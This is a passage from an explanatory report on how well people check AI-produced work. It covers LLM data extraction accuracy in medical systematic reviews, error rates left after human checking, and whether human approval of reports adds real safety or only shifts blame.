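In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A person who checks a report claim by claim also misses omissions, because a missing fact has no claim to check. Reviewers should therefore spend part of the review considering what the report ought to contain, before they read it.

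### Human checking in medical reviews

Systematic reviews in medicine are a useful test case because reviewers had strict checking routines before AI arrived. They now use AI to search for studies, decide which ones qualify and extract data (copying details such as patient numbers and outcomes into a table). The search can miss relevant studies, and checking the table won't recover them.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* describes the human standard it used in orthopaedics. Two medical students extracted the data separately and settled their differences, and then a more senior doctor checked the result. AI could replace one of the students, or it could do the first extraction alone and a person could check it.

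*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that a single model was about 80% accurate. When GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same data, 94% of the values they agreed on were correct. Because about 6% were wrong despite the agreement, disagreement is the more useful signal, as it is with repeated runs of one agent. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement with human reviewers and errors in 5.2% of the extracted data. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better.

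Reported accuracy depends heavily on which data a study counts. Challener and O'Horo (2026) criticise a trial that reported 100% accuracy for OpenAI's o3. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as time, place and a short summary. None of the fields required the numerical results that a review needs to combine.

These accuracy figures compare a model's output with a human standard before anyone has corrected it. The experiment by Irons and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many errors remain after a person checks the table. In a table of 1,000 entries with a 5.2% error rate, 52 entries are wrong. A checker who catches 74% of errors leaves about 14, while one who relies on AI explanations and catches 41% leaves about 31. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, which would leave more.

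*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested the reverse of human review by having a model check a human's table that contained deliberate errors. The model did badly. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and missed every swapped row and column. The swaps put wrong data in 40 cells, and the model cited page numbers to support the wrong data.

The case for having a person and an AI extract data separately is stronger, because each can catch the other's errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit of 340 statistical claims in which a person and an agent agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. Separate extraction saves less time than reviewing a draft, because the person has to work without seeing the AI's answers. It is better suited to the numbers that determine a review's conclusion than to routine details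 such as where a study took place.

### Does approval by a person make a report safer?

One view is that a person must approve any conclusion with serious consequences. A person can know things the agent doesn't, such as how the council will use a subsidence figure, and can take responsibility for the decision. Responsibility may also make people more careful, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability.

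The opposing view is that approval often transfers blame without improving the answer. Suppose a council officer has ten minutes to approve the report with 100 claims. If each claim takes two minutes to check, the officer can check five, and a random five would contain 0.15 errors on average. The approved report is almost as unreliable as before, but the council can now blame the officer if the pool has to close.

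Experts can also approve work without checking it carefully. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 peer reviewers, and 77% said they didn't check references thoroughly. A reviewer's approval is therefore not proof that the citations are sound.

The two views are compatible, because the first is mainly about who should decide and the second is about whether review improves the decision. A council may want an engineer to decide whether the pool stays open even if the engineer finds no errors in the report. But it shouldn't count the engineer's signature as a safety check unless they had time and evidence to find a mistake and the power to withhold approval.

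*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an experiment in AI-run social science, scores a run as successfully containing a failure if the human lead withholds approval because of a design flaw. A full assessment of review would also have to count sound work that the reviewer wrongly stopped.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers with relevant expertise who don't benefit from approving the output, and moving them between tasks to prevent fatigue. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time. A decline could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking carefully. To find out which, an organisation can plant a few known errors in reports, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove any they miss before anyone uses the reports.
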